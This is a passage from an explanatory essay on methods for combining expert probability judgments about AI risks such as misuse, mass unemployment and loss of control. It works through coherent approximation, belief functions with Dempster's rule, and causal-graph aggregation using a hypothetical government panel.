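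If each expert knows about only one of the harms and wrote 1% for the other because the form required a number, 50% is too low. Using each expert's figure only for the harm they have studied gives 49% for misuse and 49% for loss of control, or 98% in total.

The same six numbers are therefore compatible with a chance of harm of 7%, 50% or 98%. To find out which is closest, the office has to ask Expert 1 why they think loss of control is so unlikely, and Expert 2 why they think misuse is. If an expert can describe reassuring test results, the office has a reason to lower its estimate. But if the expert says the subject is outside their field, the office should leave that expert's 1% out of both formulas.

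## How can probabilities for different events be combined?

Suppose the checks show that the AI panel's three experts had different events in mind, and the government office decides to trust each of them on their own event. It then puts the chance of an attack at 10%, mass unemployment at 40% and loss of control at 5%, and it can compare its three programs without averaging the experts' probabilities. The chance that at least one of these harms will happen must be between 40% and 55%, by the rules of probability alone.

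### What the probability rules settle

The chance of at least one of these events can't be lower than the economist's 40% for mass unemployment, which is one of them. It would be exactly 40% if attacks and loss of control could happen only alongside mass unemployment.

The upper bound comes from adding up the three numbers. The sum, 55%, counts some worlds more than once, namely those in which two or three harms happen, so it can be too high but never too low. It is exactly right if no two harms can happen together. In general,

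P(at least one) = 10% + 40% + 5% − P(attack and unemployment) − P(attack and loss of control) − P(unemployment and loss of control) + P(all three).

To narrow the range, the office has to learn how likely the harms are to occur together. It could ask how likely mass unemployment would be if the attack happened. If the answer is 50%, there is a 5% chance that both occur, so the chance of at least one of them is 45%. Loss of control can add zero to five percentage points, so the range narrows to 45–50%.

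If the harms were independent, meaning that none of them made any other more or less likely, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 48.7%. But rapid progress in AI would presumably make all three more likely. The harms would then tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one would be below 48.7%.

The range is often enough to make a decision. If the office would create an emergency fund whenever the chance of any harm exceeds 30%, it can go ahead. It would need to ask about overlap only if its threshold lay between 40% and 55%. However, the range is calculated as if the three answers were correct, so it is not a margin of error. If the economist's 40% is wrong, the true chance could lie well outside the range.

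### Finding the nearest coherent probabilities

The bounds exist only if the experts' probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose one expert gives misuse of AI a probability of 10%, another gives loss of control 20%, and a third gives "either" 15%. These numbers are inconsistent, because "either" includes loss of control, so its probability must be at least 20%.

Averaging can produce incoherent probabilities even if every expert is coherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with two events, p and q, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Alice gives p 75% and q 20%. Bob gives p 60% and "p and q" 40%. Chris gives both q and "p and q" 0%. Averaging the available answers for each event gives q 10% and "p and q" 20%, which is impossible because "p and q" can't be more likely than q.

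Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed a remedy in 2006, the coherent approximation principle. It selects the coherent probabilities closest to all the stated ones, usually by minimizing the sum of squared differences. If every expert is coherent and answers every question, the result is the ordinary average.

Of the three AI answers, the 10% for misuse conflicts with nothing, so it stays. The other two must be made equal. Raising "either" from 15% to 20% would give a sum of squared changes of 5² = 25, and so would lowering loss of control from 20% to 15%. Moving each of them halfway gives only 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. The result is 10% for misuse, 17.5% for loss of control and 17.5% for "either".

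These numbers make "either" exactly as probable as loss of control, which implies that misuse never happens without loss of control. None of the experts suggested this. The method changes the answers only as much as it must to make them coherent, and coherence requires only that "either" be at least as probable as loss of control.

The conflict could also come from the wording. The third expert may have had a narrower idea of "loss of control" than the second, in which case 17.5% is a compromise between the probabilities of two different events. So the office should ask the experts about the conflict before using a program to remove it.

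Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) developed the approach further in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*. They point out that ordinary averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, but experts may prefer to judge only some events. Their method lets experts choose the events they feel comfortable judging.

Whatever happens, the adjusted probabilities never have a worse total Brier score, a measure of accuracy, than the original ones. The total is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the AI example, it falls by 0.05125 if only misuse occurs and by 0.00125 if only loss of control occurs, both harms occur or neither does. The score never gets worse because moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set of probabilities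 brings them closer to every coherent set, and each possible outcome is itself a coherent set made up of ones and zeros.

The guarantee applies only to the total. If loss of control happens, 20% was a better forecast for that event than 17.5%. With several experts, their average score is guaranteed to improve, but some individual scores may get worse.

Finding the exact answer can take impractically long when there are many events. The earlier paper by Predd and colleagues therefore enforces coherence in small groups, such as "p", "q" and "p and q", and goes through the groups repeatedly. The result may not be fully coherent, but the accuracy guarantee still holds. On the largest of five real datasets, which had 1,598 forecasts, this took about 10 seconds, while Osherson and Vardi's program took hours.

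Each participant in those five sets had judged 34 randomly chosen events, of which 24 were combinations such as "p or q". The table shows the average Brier scores.

| Subject and forecasters | Original answers | Each person made coherent | Simple averages | Whole panel made coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (47 business students) | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators (31 students) | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
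| Basketball game 1 (29 fans) | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball game 2 (36 fans) | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution (17 homeowners) | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The forecasts in the last column were guaranteed to score better than both the original answers and the simple averages, so the data add only the size of the gain. Compared with simple averages, the gain was large for stocks and small elsewhere. The stock questions drew on 30 basic events instead of 10, so two people judged the same event less often, which left fewer answers to average. The large gain for stocks is encouraging for panels whose members answer different questions. But the combined stock forecasts scored barely better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything.

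Predd and colleagues also used a measure for which there is no guarantee, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. In four of the five sets, making the whole panel's forecasts coherent did worse by this measure than just making each person's forecasts coherent. Few of these forecasters were experts.

Later work gives some forecasters more influence than others. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* weights forecasters by credibility, and *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* gives less weight to those whose own forecasts are less coherent. The second method is risky when experts disagree about framing. An expert who reads "loss of control" broadly in one question and narrowly in the next will look incoherent, and may lose weight because of the organizer's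 wording.

The office's original three answers are already coherent, so the method returns 10%, 40% and 5% unchanged. It resolves conflicts between answers, but the chance that at least one of the events happens could still be anywhere from 40% to 55%.

### Filling in the missing opinions

Another approach is to work out what probabilities each expert must, or might, assign to the events they skipped. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew examines this approach in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (2022) and rejects four proposals before making his own.

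One proposal is to average the available answers and rescale the averages to sum to one, and another is coherent approximation. Pettigrew's objection to both starts from an example, relabeled here to match the AI panel. Exactly one of three things will happen: misuse comes first, loss of control comes first, or neither happens. Expert 1 gives these probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. Expert 2 gives misuse 20% and loss of control 60%, and leaves "neither" blank.

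| Method | Misuse | Loss of control | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available answers and rescale | 13.0% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Coherent approximation (least squares) | 11.25% | 46.25% | 42.5% |
| Fill in the blank, then average | 15% | 50% | 35% |

Expert 2's two answers leave exactly 20% for "neither". Pettigrew argues that writing down a number an expert is already committed to should not change the result, a principle he calls Extension Invariance. Rescaled averages and coherent approximation both violate it because they treat Expert 2's blank as having no opinion about "neither", so Expert 1's 50% has too much influence on the result.

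Changing the weights doesn't fix coherent approximation. In a blog post, *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), Pettigrew tried dividing each expert's influence by the number of questions they answered, but the results with and without the blank still differed. In the 2022 paper, he proves that the problem arises for every distance measure that is differentiable, meaning it has a slope everywhere.

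Averaging and rescaling can also fail. Suppose one expert gives only "misuse or loss of control", at 20%, and another gives only "loss of control or neither", at 30%. Together the two events cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 50%. Rescaling would require a probability for each of the three separate outcomes, which neither expert gave.

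An expert who had to think about "neither" might change her other answers too. For example, someone who gives rain and sun 50% each may lower both when she realizes that it could be misty. Pettigrew replies to this objection that his principle concerns what the expert's actual opinions commit her to, not what she would think in other circumstances. That seems right for a summary of what the panel believes now, but an office that wants the best estimate should still ask her to reconsider.

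Pettigrew also argues from accuracy. Suppose chance determines whether each of two experts writes down the implied number or leaves it out. The average of the four possible least-squares results is then the ordinary linear pool of the completed answers, and this pool has a better expected Brier score than coherent approximation. The argument assumes that the gaps are unrelated to what the experts believe. On an AI panel, the gaps probably depend on those beliefs, since people tend to skip the subjects they know least about.

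Extension Invariance doesn't help when an expert's answers don't determine the missing probabilities. Suppose Expert 1 says only that misuse has an 80% probability of coming first, and Expert 2 says only that loss of control has an 80% probability of coming first. The office can't accept both numbers, because only one harm can come first. Each expert leaves 20% for the other outcomes, and it could be divided among them in many ways.

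Two of the proposals Pettigrew rejects deal with this by considering all the ways to complete each expert's answers. One is to choose the probabilities closest to the two sets of completions, measuring the distance to either the nearest or the furthest member of each set. The other is to take every average of possible completions and choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

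| Method | Misuse | Loss of control | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest, by nearest completions | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Closest, by furthest completions | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Highest-entropy average | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Pettigrew's proposal | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Pettigrew finds 0% and 20% too extreme. To get 0% for "neither", both experts would have to give it no chance, and to get 20%, each would have to rule out the other's concern. He proposes applying entropy to one expert at a time, filling in each expert's missing probabilities as evenly as their stated probabilities and evidence allow. Expert 1's probabilities become 80%, 10% and 10%, and Expert 2's become 10%, 80% and 10%. He then pools these with whatever formula one prefers.

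The experts' answers don't determine whether "neither" should get 0%, 10% or 20%. Pettigrew's argument for 10% is that anyone who speaks for others should attribute as little to them as possible. He has in mind groups that count as agents in their own right, such as a scientific paper's co-authors or a company whose liability a court is assessing. He thinks the method may also suit summaries of individual opinions, but leaves that to future work.

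The most even completion can go wrong for the AI panel, whose three harms can happen together. If the experts have no relevant evidence about the harms they did not mention, this completion assigns each of those harms a probability of 50% and treats all the harms as independent.

| | Attack | Mass unemployment | Loss of control | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | 10% | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
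| Economist | 50% | 40% | 50% | 85% |
| Safety researcher | 50% | 50% | 5% | 76.3% |
| Linear pool | 36.7% | 46.7% | 35% | 79.6% |

The probability of an attack has more than tripled, and that of loss of control has risen from 5% to 35%. The chance of at least one harm is far above the 55% that follows from trusting each expert on their own event. Logarithmic pooling puts that chance at 73.8%, which is hardly better. If a fourth expert added a harm she considered almost impossible, the other three would each be assigned a probability of 50% for it, and its pooled probability would be above 37%.

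For a yes-or-no event, 50% is the most even probability, but it is a strange figure to attribute to an economist who has never thought about loss of control. Pettigrew's clause about evidence could prevent this. If each panelist accepted the other two experts' figures as evidence, everyone's completed answers would be 10%, 40% and 5%, and the pool would put the chance of at least one harm at 48.7%. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as each expert's evidence, and Pettigrew offers no procedure for determining this. The office would do better to ask the economist whether she has a view on loss of control and, if she has none, to use a method that can record "no view", such as belief functions.

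### Letting experts keep their own categories

Some experts have views on the whole problem but divide it up differently. Bordley (2009), in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, warns that requiring them all to use the same partition could make their probabilities less informative, because experts often think about the same problem in quite different ways. His method lets each expert use their own partition, and uses their probabilities to update a client's beliefs about the event that interests the client.

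Starting from the client's event is useful even without a special formula. Suppose the office wants the probability that AI contributes to at least 10,000 deaths by 2040. A biologist divides the future by who will be able to make dangerous pathogens with AI, and gives 70% to "only governments" and 30% to "small groups too". A lawyer divides it by regulation, and gives 40% to "binding international controls" and 60% to "national rules at most". The two partitions have no category in common, so the experts' probabilities can't be averaged.

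The office can convert both experts' answers into probabilities of the same event, 10,000 deaths, by estimating the chance of that event under each possibility the experts considered. If it puts the chance at 2% when only governments have the ability and 20% when small groups have it too, the biologist's answers imply 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%, or 7.4%. If it puts the chance at 2% with international controls and 8% without them, the lawyer's answers imply 5.6%.

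The weak point is that the office supplied the four connecting probabilities itself. It could instead ask the biologist and the lawyer for them, which would preserve each expert's way of thinking and require only two more questions each. Even then, a single average of 7.4% and 5.6% would not account for the possibility that controls keep pathogens out of the hands of small groups, and neither expert has said how strong that connection is.

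### Which lists of events force a linear pool?

Once the experts know about each other's events, the office could ask all of them about all three harms. It would not want to ask about every combination, since a fourth harm would raise the number of events from 256 to 65,536.

The proof that only linear pools give the same result before and after merging events assumed that the list of events included every combination of them. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, drop that assumption and require only that the list, which they call an agenda, include "not A" whenever it includes A. They ask which pooling rules remain if the group's probability for each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event and the rule respects certain kinds of agreement.

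The answer depends on how much agreement the rule has to respect. For the three harms, linear pooling is the only option under a requirement called consensus compatibility. If every expert's answers leave room for being certain of some event, including a combination that is not on the list, then the group's answers must leave room for it too. (*Consensus in Motion* (2025) uses the same name for a simpler rule, that the group must be certain of an event if every member is.)

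This requirement rules out two methods an organizer might find attractive, one of which is taking the median probability for each harm. Suppose each of the three experts is certain that the harm in their own field will happen and that the other two will not. All three are then certain that at least one harm will happen, but the median for every harm is zero, so the combined forecast gives no chance of any harm.

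The other is to give each expert full weight in their own field. Suppose the specialist rules out an attack but is certain of unemployment, the economist rules out unemployment but is certain of loss of control, and the researcher rules out loss of control but is certain of an attack. Again, all three are certain that at least one harm will occur. But if the office listens to each expert only about their own field, it concludes that none of the harms will occur.

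The simpler rule allows both methods because the three harms are logically independent, which makes any three probabilities for them coherent. When events are more closely connected, even the simpler rule can require a linear pool. It does so, for example, when the list includes three outcomes and exactly one of them must happen.

The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers. If each expert gives 90% to their own concern and 5% to the others, the median is 5% for every harm, so the chance of at least one can be no more than 15%, even though every expert puts it at 90% or higher. Linear pooling gives 33.3% for each harm, which leaves the chance of at least one anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. That range is compatible with what the experts believe, but it loses most of the information in their judgments. An office that cares about the chance of at least one harm should include that event in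 the list it asks experts about.

These results apply only if all the experts give probabilities for the same list of events. If the specialist has no opinion about unemployment, the office can listen to her only about attacks without overriding any of her opinions. So the theorem does not count against trusting each expert on their own event when that is the only event they know about.

### Who decides which events are basic?

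Asking about combinations also has a drawback, because people usually judge "rain or heat" by thinking about rain, heat, and how the two are related. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) therefore suggest first pooling the basic events, called premises, and letting the results constrain the probabilities of everything else. They show that under similar requirements the premises must again be pooled linearly, with the same weights for every premise.

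The choice of premises can change the answer. Suppose Expert 1 puts the chance of misuse at 90% and the chance of loss of control at 10%, and Expert 2 does the reverse. Both consider the harms independent, so each puts the chance of at least one at 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. If the premises are the two harms, pooling gives 50% for each. The office must then decide how the harms are related. If it treats them as independent, as the experts do, the chance of at least one is 75%. If "at least one" is itself a premise, pooling gives 91%.

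The office could keep the 91% by averaging the experts' probabilities for each combination of outcomes. But the chance of both harms would then be 9%, when independence would require 50% × 50%, or 25%. The office can preserve either the experts' agreement on the chance of at least one harm or their agreement that the harms are independent, but not both.

Dietrich and List note that agreement on a derived event may be "spurious", because the experts may reach it from incompatible premises. The two experts here do so, but that alone doesn't mean the office should ignore their agreement. If one expert is right about everything and the office can't tell which, 91% is correct. If each expert could be right about one harm and wrong about the other, for unrelated reasons, 75% makes more sense.

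Dietrich and List admit that no purely formal test identifies the basic events, since one can usually build the "basic" ones out of the others. They consider a language-based test, which counts an event as basic if a suitable language can express it without words such as "and" or "or". "It will rain or it will snow" would then not be basic. But "AI will cause serious harm" would pass, even though it covers several events, which is the source of the panel's difficulty. They also offer a definition that avoids the issue by counting as a premise any event whose group probability ought to depend only on the experts' probabilities for it. They acknowledge that this gives no guidance about which events those are.

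So the choice of premises can be a framing disagreement. A security specialist who studies attacks and shutdown failures separately will want them as separate premises. Someone who thinks both would result from reckless competition between companies may prefer to judge "serious harm" as a whole, or to make the competition a premise. The experts know better than the office which events they can judge directly. They should name those events before anyone gives a number, because an office that already knows the answers could choose its premises to get 75% or 91%. If the experts can't agree on the premises, the office can calculate the result with each list and report both.

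## Can a method record that an expert has no view on part of the problem?

If a method fills in an expert's missing opinions as evenly as possible, it can record a 50% probability of loss of control for an economist who has never thought about it. The theory of belief functions lets her record that she has no view. She still has 100% to distribute, but she can put some of it on a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the theory's foundations in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book.

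### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. You can put a weight of 1/6 on "star" and 2/6 on "blank". The 3/6 for the unseen faces goes on the set "star or blank", because you don't know how to divide it.

Write m(B) for the weight on a set B. For any event A,

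Belief(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie inside A,

Plausibility(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A.

Belief measures the evidence for an event, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. If you had seen all six faces, both numbers would equal the ordinary probability.

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe an engineer who knows only one of the three components that could have caused a failure, and gives it a 30% probability of being the cause. A belief function can leave the other 70% undivided, instead of giving 35% to each of the two components she knows nothing about.

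The security specialist can do the same. Suppose the list of possible outcomes is that misuse comes first, loss of control comes first, or neither happens. She puts 10% on misuse and the other 90% on the list as a whole. Misuse then has a belief of 10% and a plausibility of 100%, while loss of control has a belief of zero and a plausibility of 90%.

Most people use "a 10% chance of misuse" differently, to imply a 90% chance that misuse won't come first. If the expert means that but has no view on what will happen instead, the organizer should assign the 90% to the set "loss of control or neither", which lowers the plausibility of misuse to 10%. The organizer has to ask her which she means.

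### Moving experts to a common list

Experts can use different lists of outcomes. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, points out that an analyst can restate all their opinions using a common refinement, a list detailed enough to contain everyone's categories.

The biologist gave 30% to small groups being able to make dangerous pathogens, and the lawyer gave 40% to binding international controls. The common refinement has four outcomes, one for each combination of who has the ability and how governments regulate it. The biologist's 30% is the total for the two outcomes in which small groups have the ability. It isn't divided between them, so the biologist doesn't have to say anything about regulation.

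The analyst still has to know what the categories mean. If two experts use "loss of control" for different events, the list needs both.

### Dempster's rule

To combine two belief functions, Dempster's rule multiplies each weight from one expert by each weight from the other, and gives the product to the outcomes that both statements allow. If no outcome fits both, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to sum to one:

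m(A) = (the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A) ÷ (1 − K),

where K is the total conflict.

Lohn writes each opinion as a triplet: the weight for catastrophe, the weight against it, and ignorance. For example, the first expert's triplet might be [0.2, 0, 0.8] and the second's [0, 0.5, 0.5].

| | Expert 2: against (0.5) | Expert 2: ignorance (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: catastrophe (0.2) | Conflict: 0.10 | Catastrophe: 0.10 |
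| Expert 1: ignorance (0.8) | Against: 0.40 | Ignorance: 0.40 |

Dividing the last three products by 0.9 gives about [0.11, 0.44, 0.44]. The combined belief in catastrophe is 11% and its plausibility is 56%.

Multiplying makes sense if the experts' evidence is independent, as with two witnesses who have never met. Wilson notes that independence can be very hard to judge in practice, and AI experts often read the same papers. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who assess the same evidence. But for these two triplets it would give [0, 0, 1], or total ignorance, because each expert has a zero where the other has an opinion.

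Because Dempster's rule assumes independence, it also fills in how events are related when the experts haven't said. For the biologist and the lawyer, it gives 30% × 40%, or 12%, to the outcome with both capable small groups and international controls, as if controls had no effect on who gets the ability. For the AI panel's original answers, with the rest left as ignorance, it gives a belief of 48.7% that at least one harm will happen. That is the figure for independent harms, but the answers imply only that the probability is at least 40%. So each expert can record having no view on the other harms, but the rule still treats the harms as independent.

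### Applying triplets to published AI forecasts

Lohn applies the triplets to a study in which a group concerned about AI put the probability of existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides the weight for catastrophe by the sum of the weights for and against. This amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would split in the same proportions as the known evidence. The same calculation gives 1/3 for the die.

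Many triplets give the same probability. For example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%, but the plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first and 99.7% in the second. The skeptics and the concerned group could even have the same belief in catastrophe, if their triplets were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively. They would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

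These triplets are mathematically possible, but nobody asked the groups for theirs. Based on the groups' arguments, Lohn expects that the concerned group had more weight for catastrophe and the skeptics had more weight against it. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

The extra questions matter because treating the remainder differently can change the result a lot. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 32%. If they represent belief that no catastrophe will occur, it gives 4.2%.

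Lohn acknowledges that the various rules can give strange and conflicting results, that none is always best, and that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility because they have had more practice with probabilities. The brief mainly aims to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. It also sets aside the ambiguity about how much destruction counts as a catastrophe, so two experts could give careful triplets for different events. Combining those triplets would repeat the office's original mistake.

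### Zadeh's objection

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* (Dezert, Tchamova and Han) discusses a version in which one doctor gives a patient a 90% chance of meningitis and a 10% chance of a brain tumor, while another gives a 90% chance of concussion and a 10% chance of a tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 1%. Dempster's rule discards the other 99% as conflict, which makes the tumor certain. The result would be the same if both doctors had given the tumor one chance in a million.

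One defense of the rule is that each doctor completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis, so if both are right about that, only the tumor is left. Logarithmic pooling also gives the tumor 100% here, so the result is at least partly due to the doctors' zeros. One remedy is discounting, which moves part of each doctor's weight to ignorance because no doctor is perfectly reliable. Other rules change where the conflicting weight goes. Ronald Yager's rule moves it to ignorance, while a rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gives each conflicting product to the set "one diagnosis or the other". *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* calculates the results of both rules for Zadeh's case.

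| Method | Tumor: belief to plausibility | Meningitis: belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 100% | 0% |
| Dempster, with each doctor 80% reliable | 10–21% | 39–50% |
| Yager | 1–100% | 0–99% |
| Dubois and Prade | 1–19% | 0–90% |
| Simple average | 10% | 45% |

The results for concussion are the same as for meningitis. Discounting gives a sensible answer, but someone has to choose the 80%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that analysts have no theory for determining beforehand when to trust the rule's result. The dispute continues, and *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) proposes another rule for such cases.

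Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, would not combine the doctors' opinions. Roughly, they imagine that each source labels the same 100 cases, and they allow combination only if one can arrange the labels so that no case gets two contradictory ones. The doctors fail this test because the first labels 90 cases meningitis, and all of the second's labels contradict that. The two triplets pass because the 20 cases that the first expert labels catastrophes can all be among the 50 that the second leaves open.

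Dempster's rule can also give an unreasonable result when conflict is low. In another example adapted from Dezert and colleagues, one expert puts 30% on misuse and 70% on "misuse or loss of control". A second puts 60% on "misuse or loss of control", 30% on "neither" and 10% on the whole list. The conflict is only 30%, but the rule returns the first expert's opinion unchanged. Because that expert ruled out "neither", the second expert's evidence for it has no effect.

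For an AI panel, some of the conflict between experts may come from the list of harms. An expert who is 90% sure of an attack contradicts one who is 90% sure of mass unemployment only if the list allows just one harm to happen. The organizer should check whether it does before choosing a rule for handling conflict.

### Combining schools of thought

When experts support rival theories, an analyst can first combine the judgments of those who share a theory. Ha-Duong (2008) tried this in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, using Morgan and Keith's interviews with 16 American climate scientists. The scientists gave probabilities for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. One was certain that it was below 1.5°C, while others allowed for more than 6°C.

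Ha-Duong sorted the scientists into four schools and combined their opinions in two steps.

1. Within a school, a "cautious" rule looks for what its members' opinions have in common. When two members have evidence for the same set of outcomes, it keeps the stronger evidence instead of adding the two together, so it doesn't count shared evidence twice.
2. Across schools, the method assumes that at least one school is right, without saying which. If one school supports outcome A and another supports B, the result supports "A or B". A school with one member counts as much as a school with eight.

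The scientists had given ordinary probabilities, which leave no room for ignorance, so Ha-Duong first converted them. The conversion assumes that each scientist took any weight that belonged to a group of outcomes and split it equally among them, and it chooses the vaguest belief function that fits. For example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 20% on the first outcome, 20% on the first two together and 60% on all three together, which makes the expert look mostly ignorant although she never said she was. Without the conversion, members of the same school contradicted each other so much that the method gave a belief of 79% to sensitivity below 1.5°C, largely because of one scientist.

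| Method | Below 1.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 23% | 65% | 11% |
| Dempster's rule, 80% reliability | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Schools of thought (belief to plausibility) | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–61% |

The opinions date from 1995, so the comparison between methods matters more than the temperatures. Dempster's rule treats 16 colleagues as independent, which makes its result far too confident. The schools method still shows that high values are plausible, but it shows almost nothing else, partly because the lone dissenter forms a school. Without that expert, the belief in the middle range would be about 13% instead of zero.

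The result also depends on how the analyst groups the experts into schools. Two of the four schools gave plausibilities of 48% and 26% to values above 4.5°C, and the other two gave practically none. The combined plausibility is 1 − 0.52 × 0.74, which matches the reported 61% apart from rounding. Adding a school can therefore raise the plausibility of an outcome but never lower it. When Ha-Duong merged the two schools that allowed high values, the plausibility fell from 61% to 15%, because the cautious rule then combined their views based on what they had in common.

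Ha-Duong grouped the scientists by the shape of their answers, but only to illustrate the method. People can give similar numbers for opposite reasons. Ha-Duong suggests studying who publishes with whom, analyzing interview transcripts, or asking the experts how their field divides into schools. Even then, some people will fit more than one school, as some of the AI experts in Field's survey apparently did. An analyst should choose the schools before seeing the numbers, and report how the result changes under other reasonable groupings.

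The method suits rival theories about one quantity. The AI panel's specialist, economist and safety researcher each consider a different harm, and all three harms could happen, so their views are not rivals in this sense.

### Ranges of probabilities and explicit priors

A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities and updates them on evidence, can record ignorance without belief functions, for example by giving a range of probabilities. The specialist could give misuse a probability of 10% and loss of control a range from 0% to 90%. Cuzzolin lists Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities among the main works on such alternatives to a single number.

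Probability ranges combine differently from belief and plausibility, although they look similar. Read as ranges, the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] means that the probability of catastrophe is at least 20%, and [0, 0.5, 0.5] means that it is at most 50%. Someone who accepts both experts' limits should conclude that it is between 20% and 50%. Dempster's rule gave 11% to 56%, which goes below the first expert's minimum, so an office that wants limits on a probability should not use that rule. But ranges may be too wide to guide a decision, and if the experts' ranges don't overlap, no probability satisfies them all.

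The other Bayesian option is an explicit prior, a stated probability for whatever the evidence leaves open. In the case of the half-seen die, if someone thinks each unseen face has a one-in-three chance of bearing a star, their probability of rolling a star is 33%. If they think the chance is one in two, it is 42%. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], nearly all of the final probability comes from the prior, and writing the prior down makes this obvious.

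The office could combine the two approaches. It would record the specialist's 10% for misuse and note that she has no view on loss of control. If it then needed a single number, it could assume a 5% chance of loss of control given that misuse does not come first, which gives 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. It should label the 5% as its own assumption, so that nobody mistakes it for the specialist's opinion and the office can replace it after consulting someone who has studied the subject.

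## How can causal models with different variables be combined?

The methods described so far combine opinions about what will happen. A government office choosing between programs also needs to know what each program would change, and experts who agree on a probability can disagree about that. Suppose two security specialists both put the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 10%. One thinks attackers would have to order synthetic DNA, so screening the orders would cut the chance to 2%. The other thinks attackers would make the DNA themselves, so screening would leave it at 10%. Any average of their original answers is 10%, which doesn't tell the office whether to pay for screening.

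If the office asked for the probability with screening and averaged the answers of 2% and 10%, it would have to ask again for every program and every combination of programs, and it still wouldn't know why the answers differ. Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about AI risk depend largely on causal premises, so it makes sense to ask for those premises directly.

### Variables, equations and interventions

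A causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model. Each of the others has an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes. A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly affect which.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation in the model with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If political conflict ruins harvests, then a ruined harvest is evidence of conflict, but burning the crops would not cause conflict.

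Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, use a standard example to distinguish causes from useful interventions. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. In the model's equation, the bottle breaks if either Suzy or Billy throws. Suzy's throw caused the breakage, but stopping her would not have saved the bottle, because Billy's rock would have hit it. A policymaker would have to stop both. Likewise, screening DNA orders might block the route most attackers would take but prevent few attacks if a second route is nearly as easy.

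### Why experts can't simply vote on the arrows

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* that pooling experts' probabilities usually doesn't preserve their causal knowledge, because averaging can destroy an independence that every expert accepts, as it did earlier with misuse and loss of control. They propose first combining the experts' judgments about which variables affect which into a single graph, and then using the experts' probabilities to fill in the numbers.

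Voting on each arrow, the obvious way to build the graph, can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an aid agency consults three experts about famine. All three think rainfall affects crop yields, but they disagree about the rest.

| | Yields affect famine | Famine affects conflict | Conflict affects yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
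| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's graph runs in a loop from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields, although no expert believes in a loop. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, no voting rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of loop-free graphs from the experts.
- Its result never contains a loop.
- It decides each arrow using only the experts' views on that arrow, and it does not favor "yes" over "no" or the reverse.
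- No single expert always gets their way.

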